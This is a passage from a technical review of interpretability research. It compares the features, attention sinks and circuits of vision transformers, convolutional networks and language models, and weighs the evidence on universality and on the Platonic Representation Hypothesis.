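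Kim and colleagues start from the claim that vision transformers are more polysemantic than convolutional networks. Neurons are harder to interpret in language models than in InceptionV1, a convolutional network, and the cause could be either the text or the transformer architecture. Vision transformers and convolutional networks both process photographs, so if the claim is right, the difference between them would point to the architecture.

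The claim has little support, though. Kim and colleagues cite three earlier works. Two of them, the mathematical framework for transformers and the toy models of superposition by Elhage and colleagues, studied small language models and small artificial networks, so neither could establish a difference between two kinds of image model. The claim therefore depends almost entirely on the third, a 2025 paper by Dreyer and colleagues about a tool for inspecting large models. The blind ratings can't settle the question either, because all three models that Kim and colleagues rated are transformers.

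A fair test of whether architecture makes neurons harder to interpret would train a convolutional network and a vision transformer of similar size on the same photographs, then have people rate neurons from both without knowing which network they came from. The transformer's neurons would have to come from its feed-forward layers, because using coordinates of the residual stream would make it look worse for a reason unrelated to how it stores features. Every layer of a transformer has to store its results in one shared space, the residual stream, which could encourage superposition. But the toy models suggest that superposition is worthwhile when features are rare, and text may contain more rare features than photographs do. Both explanations could be true, so it is too early to attribute the trouble with neurons mainly to architecture.

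### Attention sinks and registers

Researchers brought sparse autoencoders to image models from language models, but they noticed attention sinks separately in both kinds of transformer. According to *OccamToken* (2026), Xiao and colleagues studied attention sinks in language models, where a few tokens receive a very large share of the attention. These are often the first tokens of a text, even when they have little to do with its meaning. Darcet and colleagues found that vision transformers produce unusually large activations at patches in uninformative parts of an image. When they added extra trained tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image, the registers absorbed the large activations.

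A common explanation for attention sinks is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) cites work showing that the vector a head copies from a sink is close to zero. A head that gives 95% of its attention to a sink therefore outputs very little, because all the other tokens share the remaining 5%. This explanation doesn't involve language. It applies only to models with attention, so sinks could not have been discovered in InceptionV1, which has no attention.

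The sinks do appear in different places. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes sinks in vision transformers as concentrated in the background near the edges of images. The difference may arise because a token in most language models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one available to every position, whereas image patches have no such order. Some language models generate text by diffusion, filling in masked tokens over several steps. According to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), these models also have sinks, but the sinks move as the model fills in the text. A fixed sink at the start is therefore not a general property of language models.

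Researchers have not settled whether the cause is the same in both kinds of model. There is some evidence for a common cause. According to the survey, the large activations in vision transformers stay fairly stable from one image to another and act like a constant bias, which is also how researchers describe sinks in language models. Jiang and colleagues traced the activations in vision transformers to a small set of neurons. They redirected these activations into an extra, untrained token, which had much the same effect as trained registers without retraining the model.

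But the large activations may also store information about the whole image. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) describes registers as places that absorb global computation, and suggests that their contents are not necessarily noise. A token that stores global information is useful only if other tokens read from it, while a token that lets heads switch off should have almost nothing to read. The two kinds of token could look identical on a map of where the model attends. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that the field lacked a practical way to tell apart the computations behind similar-looking sinks.

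Models that combine an image encoder with a language model provide some evidence for the switching-off account. In these models, some image tokens act as sinks alongside the usual text token. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* found that removing an image sink from a model with full attention returns its share of attention to the text sink, not to the relevant part of the image, and hardly changes the answers. We would expect this if the attention had been idle, but it doesn't show that sinks in a standalone vision transformer are idle too.

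### The argument over branching out

In March 2024, Sonia Joseph argued for much more work of this kind in the post *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*. Joseph wrote it with Nanda, who a year earlier had guessed that extra effort should go to language models. The post introduced Prisma, a software library that adapts standard language-model techniques to vision transformers. Joseph argued that building up the field was "crucial" for safety because the most advanced AI systems increasingly handle images as well as text, and research on anything other than language was lagging behind.

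The post's own experiments gave mixed results. One used the logit lens, which feeds a model's intermediate activations straight into its final layer to see what it would predict at that point. A vision transformer normally classifies an image from one special token that gathers information from the patches, but Joseph applied the final layer to every patch. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, this labelled the cat patches as cat and the toilet patches as toilet, even though the model had learned only to give each image a single label. But it also labelled the centre of a green apple as a bagel. The technique worked badly in early layers, and Joseph warned that those readings might be misleading.

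In another experiment, changing an activation in a single attention head switched the model's prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. Joseph left open whether the head plays the same role for other images.

Some ideas from language models were harder to apply to image models. An induction head depends on an earlier occurrence of the current token, but image patches attend to each other in both directions, so "earlier" has no clear meaning. Joseph listed whether image models have an equivalent as an open problem. Image models also lack a fixed vocabulary like a language model's tokens, so a yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch" or "bird".

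One commenter thought that studying several kinds of model was a reasonable way to diversify research, but objected to calling it crucial when mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. By analogy, the commenter argued, many countries will eventually need fusion plants, but that is no reason to study how to build them in many countries before anyone has shown that fusion power works. The commenter also asked why the key methods would succeed on language but fail on images. Joseph replied, "I mostly agree".

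The later results support much of this objection. Sparse autoencoders worked on InceptionV1 and on three vision transformers, and the obstacles Kim and colleagues met were mostly technical and fixable. If the main methods carry over this well, developing them separately for images is less urgent. But someone had to try them on image models to find this out, and the commenter accepted that such checks were worth making.

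Kim and colleagues also came close to the kind of usefulness the commenter wanted, which was to do something better than existing methods. Image classifiers often rely on misleading cues, such as graffiti as a sign of a freight car. For seven classes, the researchers found the misleading feature from the circuit of a single image and removed it. The model's score for separating real members of a class from images that contain only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its overall accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. An existing method scored higher, at 0.917, but it has to analyse all the training images in a class rather than one.

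A second commenter suggested that studying images might also make some general insights easier to find. Image models are often much smaller than language models of comparable ability. Researchers can also know exactly what the right output is, for instance when a model has to reproduce its input image or a three-dimensional scene they designed. In language modelling, nobody knows the ideal probability for each next word.

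The curve detectors show this advantage. Both Gorton and Kim et al. could draw curves at known angles and check how the detectors responded, which is much harder to do for most features of text. But the commenter was mainly thinking of models that generate or reconstruct images, and these studies looked at classifiers and models that learn general representations, so they don't test the stronger form of the argument.

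The commenter also suspected that language seems more transparent than it is, because researchers look for concepts that already have names and may dismiss anything else as uninterpretable. With images, they would have to deal with useful concepts that have no name. Joseph went further and suggested that language might be the special case, related to other kinds of data as ordinary algebra is to abstract algebra.

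The middle layers of the vision transformers give some support to the worry about names. Raters found them harder to interpret than the early and late layers, and Kim and colleagues describe features there for things like vanishing points or the space between two objects. Such features may be coherent but still score badly because people struggle to put them into words. However, Kim and colleagues point out that researchers have seen similarly abstract features in the middle layers of language models, so the problem may not be specific to images.

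There is less evidence so far that solving the problem on images would help with language. The studies of vision transformers adapted techniques from language research. Over a longer period, ideas have moved in both directions. Sparse autoencoders are a form of dictionary learning, which Olshausen and Field used in the 1990s to model how the visual cortex might represent images.

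## Do image and language models learn the same features and circuits?

*Zoom In* had only anecdotal evidence for universality, all of it from image models. Researchers have since measured universality directly, mostly in language models, by comparing models that differ to varying degrees. The most similar models differ only in the random seed, which determines a network's initial weights, while others differ in architecture or in the type of data they were trained on. If two language models that differ only in their seed turn out differently, we should expect even less agreement between a language model and an image model.

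The comparisons also vary in what counts as "the same". In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of universality. Models may contain similar information, carry out a function through the same steps, or have individual components that do the same job. Models that contain similar information can still compute it with different circuits. For example, two models might both represent the answer to 56 + 14 as 70, but one might add the digits and carry while the other retrieves the sum from memory.

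### Retraining the same language model

Gurnee and colleagues tested individual neurons under the most favourable conditions they could find. They compared five GPT-2 language models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

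score = average over the other models of (max *ρ* − max *ρ*₀).

Here *ρ* is the correlation with a real neuron, and *ρ*₀ is the correlation with a random mixture of a layer's neurons. If individual neurons have no special significance, the mixtures correlate just as well and the score is close to zero.

They called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, though they acknowledged that any threshold would be arbitrary. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 passed, and about 4% did in a small one. The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. For example, one fires when the previous token contains a comma, and another in medical text. Some neurons control how much an attention head attends to the first token, which effectively switches the head on or off. This fits the account that attention sinks are a way of switching heads off.

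*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Few neurons were universal, meaning that they matched across models, but removing them significantly worsened the models' predictions. Universal neurons appeared early in training, and over 80% of them remained universal at later stages.

However, two models could share many features while sharing few neurons, because under superposition they could spread the same features across their neurons differently. Comparing the features that sparse autoencoders recover should avoid this problem if the autoencoders give consistent results.

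### Retraining the autoencoder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, checked this by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions of length one), once for the encoder's directions and once for the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

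By this standard, two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features, and two trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had good explanations, so even an interpretable feature may not appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

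The share of features that reappear across training runs depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose mainly used the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 of these on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. With the older type, which penalises total activity, 81% of features were stable and 0.3% were unstable, but it captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

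Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable features, the ones that reproduce across runs, did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing unstable ones. Many of the unstable features respond to rare word fragments or to punctuation. As a group, the unstable features still lie in a lower-dimensional subspace that is much the same from run to run, though two autoencoders can have different feature directions within it.

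They also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically generated explanations of the features could still score well, but few features were stable. Reproducibility is therefore a useful check on interpretability, since a feature can have a convincing explanation without reflecting anything the model has learned.

The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its settings and the amount of training data. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that 64% of features in Pythia 70M were stable when 64 were active at a time, but only 3% when 256 were. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B. One trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations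 only slightly worse than one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched the other's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

A feature may appear in an image model's autoencoder dictionary but not in a language model's, or the reverse, either because the models differ or because one autoencoder missed it. Before attributing the difference to the models, researchers need to measure how much the dictionaries of two autoencoders trained on the same model differ.

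### Changing the architecture

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) included this kind of control when they compared Pythia 160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba, a language model architecture without attention heads, carries information forward in a running state that it updates at every token. Both models were trained on the same text dataset.

The researchers trained autoencoders on every layer of Pythia and Mamba. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over a million tokens. They then repeated the search in a Pythia model with a different seed, and in new autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

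| Where they searched for matches | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia with a different seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with retrained autoencoders | 0.81 |

The average was only 0.02 lower when the architecture changed than when the seed changed. The neurons of the two architectures had almost no similarity, so comparing neurons alone would not have revealed this agreement.

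The 0.81 can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42% because the two studies counted different things. Wang and colleagues used the older, more stable type of autoencoder, compared activations instead of weights, and allowed several features to have the same partner. They also searched almost 590,000 Mamba features for each Pythia feature's match. The near-perfect matches were mostly simple features that fire on a single token, and detecting common tokens is useful in any model that processes text. More complex features tended to match less well.

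Mamba has no attention heads, so it can't contain an induction head, but it can still continue a repeated sequence. In a separate study of circuits, Wang and colleagues replaced parts of Mamba's activations with those from an altered prompt to find which parts carried the information needed to do this. They found that when the text contains A followed by B, a short convolution combines the two tokens and Mamba writes the result into its running state, mainly in layer 17 of 24. When A appears again, Mamba uses that state to predict B.

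A transformer does much the same thing when it stores a record of A at B's position and an induction head later looks it up. Mamba writes the information one position later, at the token after B, and the researchers do not know why. They describe the algorithm as the same in both architectures, but they compared the circuits only qualitatively.

This is good evidence that models with different architectures can learn the same features and at least one of the same algorithms. But both models were learning to predict the next token of the same text, which is a strong reason for them to develop similar features, so the result doesn't show whether image models learn them too.

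### Giving images to language models

Researchers can't compare an image model and a language model by recording their activations on the same tokens, but they can study a single model that accepts both images and text. In 2024 Anthropic researchers reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that features in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to images of the same things they responded to in text, even though the autoencoder that found them had trained on text alone. But Claude 3 Sonnet itself had trained on images, which may have taught it to represent a picture and its description in the same way. The result shows that one model can use the same feature for images and text, but not that separate models would develop that feature independently. The same limitation applies to CLIP's neuron for yellow.

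*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that avoids most of this problem. It combines GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, with BEIT, an image encoder trained without text. A single linear layer converts BEIT's output for each of 196 image patches into an input for GPT-J. Only this layer was trained on captioned images, while GPT-J's weights stayed fixed.

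The translation from images into words takes place inside GPT-J, not in the linear layer. The tokens closest to the linear layer's outputs described the images no better than tokens chosen from random vectors. But one of GPT-J's neurons, in layer 14, fires on the parts of an image that show a horse, and its output weights make words such as "horses" and "racing" more likely.

The researchers found such neurons by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the caption word's score. The product estimates how much the neuron contributed to that word. Removing up to 6,400 of the neurons with the highest estimates, about 1.4% of the total, reduced the word's probability by 80% on average, while removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect. Some of this difference was expected because the researchers chose the neurons for their estimated effect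 on the word. But the chosen neurons also picked out the relevant objects in images better than random neurons did.

A single linear map from BEIT to GPT-J can activate the right neurons even though the two models were trained separately, so their representations of objects must have something in common. However, the map was trained on captions to give GPT-J inputs that make it produce the right words, so some of the alignment comes from that training. The experiments also link images to the words that GPT-J writes, which is weaker evidence that the same neurons fire when it reads about horses. They do not show that BEIT and GPT-J have similar circuits.

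### Dictionaries shared by images and text

Another approach is to train one autoencoder on several models or types of data, so that each dictionary entry has the same index across all of them. But the training itself can produce the agreement that researchers are testing for.

In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) trained a shared dictionary on activations from the image model DINO, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder. Their method adds up the three models' scores for each feature and activates the same features in all three. It also trains the features from each model to reconstruct the activations of the others. The method scored 0.80 out of 1 for conceptual agreement, compared with 0.22 for an earlier method that does not force the models to use the same features.

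A version of SPARC without this constraint selected features separately for each source. In that version, 49% of the dictionary entries were active for only two of the three sources, and almost half never fired for CLIP's text. The sources did not reliably agree without the constraint, even though CLIP's image and text encoders were trained together on captioned images. The high score therefore shows that researchers can build a shared dictionary, but not that the models had converged on their own.

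*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) points out the same issue in a study of four language models. SPARC's features correlated most strongly across the models when it selected the active features jointly for all four, which partly guarantees that they fire together. When it selected them separately for each model, SPARC fell behind the researchers' own method. Separate selection would also be a fairer test for images and text, but this study did not include images.

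Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained autoencoders on a single model's activations for image patches and text tokens together. In one layer, the features scored 0.49 on images and 0.87 on text for how consistently each had one meaning. An inconsistent feature for a park bench might also fire on the surrounding grass.

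Liao and colleagues then added a penalty that encourages features to cover coherent regions of an image. In one layer, this raised the share of features with consistent explanations across images and text by 4.3%. The penalty applies only to image patches, so it does not directly reward consistency between images and text. But the underlying model was trained on both, which leaves the same uncertainty as with Claude 3 Sonnet.

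### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the broadest claim about separately trained models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they argue that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption are two views of the same world, so image and language models might come to represent that world in similar ways as they improve.

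Their measure avoids having to match individual neurons or features. An image model processes a set of pictures and a language model processes their captions. For each picture and its caption, one lists the *k* nearest other items in each model's space and calculates how many the lists have in common:

alignment = average over *i* of |*N*_image(*i*) ∩ *N*_text(*i*)| / *k*.

If *k* is 10 and the two lists for a picture share three items, that picture scores 0.3. In a set of 1,000 pictures, two unrelated models would average about 0.01. Huh and colleagues reported that larger image and language models agree more about which items are similar than smaller ones do.

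Several papers from 2026 challenge this result. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares the scores with those expected without any alignment, which matters because larger models offer more opportunities for chance similarity. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) notes that the usual procedure reports the highest similarity between any pair of layers. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 such pairs, so the best score will be fairly high even if the similarities are mostly noise. Lim and colleagues report that correcting for chance largely removes the convergence on measures that compare the overall shape of the two spaces, but agreement about near neighbours remains.

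*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that even that local agreement falls when the set of images grows and *k* stays the same. In a small set, the nearest neighbours of a dog photograph may be any other dogs, while in a huge set they may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose. Image and language models agree at the coarse level almost as well as two models of the same type do, but they agree less about the order of items within a class. More detailed captions help only up to a point. The trend with ability also levels off, since recent language models that reason better do not align better with image models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by neighbours.

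Other critics question the interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across types of data but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, and the paper objects that representations can't converge to a distribution because a distribution is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. If a feature fires for dogs and for foxes at dusk, it might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or fox at dusk". Olah and colleagues had a similar worry about correlated neurons.

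The best-supported claim is that image and language models group things in roughly similar ways, which gives researchers some idea of which concepts to look for in both. But two models can both represent dogs as more similar to wolves than to cars without sharing a dog feature, and comparing these similarities doesn't show how either model computes its representations.

### One task, two circuits

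Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared circuits directly in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. They gave five tasks, each in an image version and a text version, to three vision-language models, which answer questions about images and text. In the counting task, for example, a model might count the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. The other tasks involved arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

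For each form of a task, the researchers estimated how much every attention head and feed-forward neuron contributed to the answer. They then took the smallest set of top-ranked components that reproduced over 80% of the model's performance. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of components in both by the number in either. They corrected this ratio for chance:

overlap = (ratio − random ratio) / (1 − random ratio).

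If two circuits have 100 components each and share 30, the ratio is 30/170, or about 0.18. If random circuits of the same sizes would have a ratio of 0.05, the corrected overlap is about 13%.

The researchers also swapped parts of the circuits, using components from the image version of a task to do the text version, and vice versa. They did this separately for the positions that hold the image or text data, the positions that hold the question, and the final position, where the model produces its answer.

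| Part of the prompt | Average overlap | Result of swapping components |
|---|---|---|
| Image or text data | Close to 0% | No better than random components |
| Question | 12% | Performance largely preserved |
| Final position | 38% | Performance largely preserved |

The overall overlap was 18%. This makes the circuits look somewhat more different than they are, because circuits of unequal size can't reach 100%. The image circuits contained 15% of the model's components and the text circuits 7%, and a text circuit that lay entirely inside an image circuit twice its size would have an overlap of only 50%.

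The swaps reveal a similarity that the overlap between components misses. Different components seem to do equivalent jobs when the model handles the question and the answer. For the data, both the components and their jobs differ. So even within one model, counting bananas in a picture starts with different computations from counting them in a list, though the later computations are similar.

This still isn't a comparison between an image model and a language model. A separate encoder processes each picture before the part of the model that Nikankin and colleagues analysed, so their image circuits leave out the stage where one would expect curve detectors. The question is also text in both versions, which makes the later stages more likely to be similar. None of the studies of images and text described here runs the test that *Zoom In* proposed, which was to find the same features in different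 models and check whether the weights connecting those features match.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that a picture's representations gradually become more like those of the matching text in later layers, but by then the model has already moved much of the picture's information to later positions in the prompt. When the researchers copied the later representations back into earlier layers, accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap with text. Doing the same with the text versions helped less in about 79% of cases, so the extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The text-like representations formed too late for the rest of the circuit to make full use of them.
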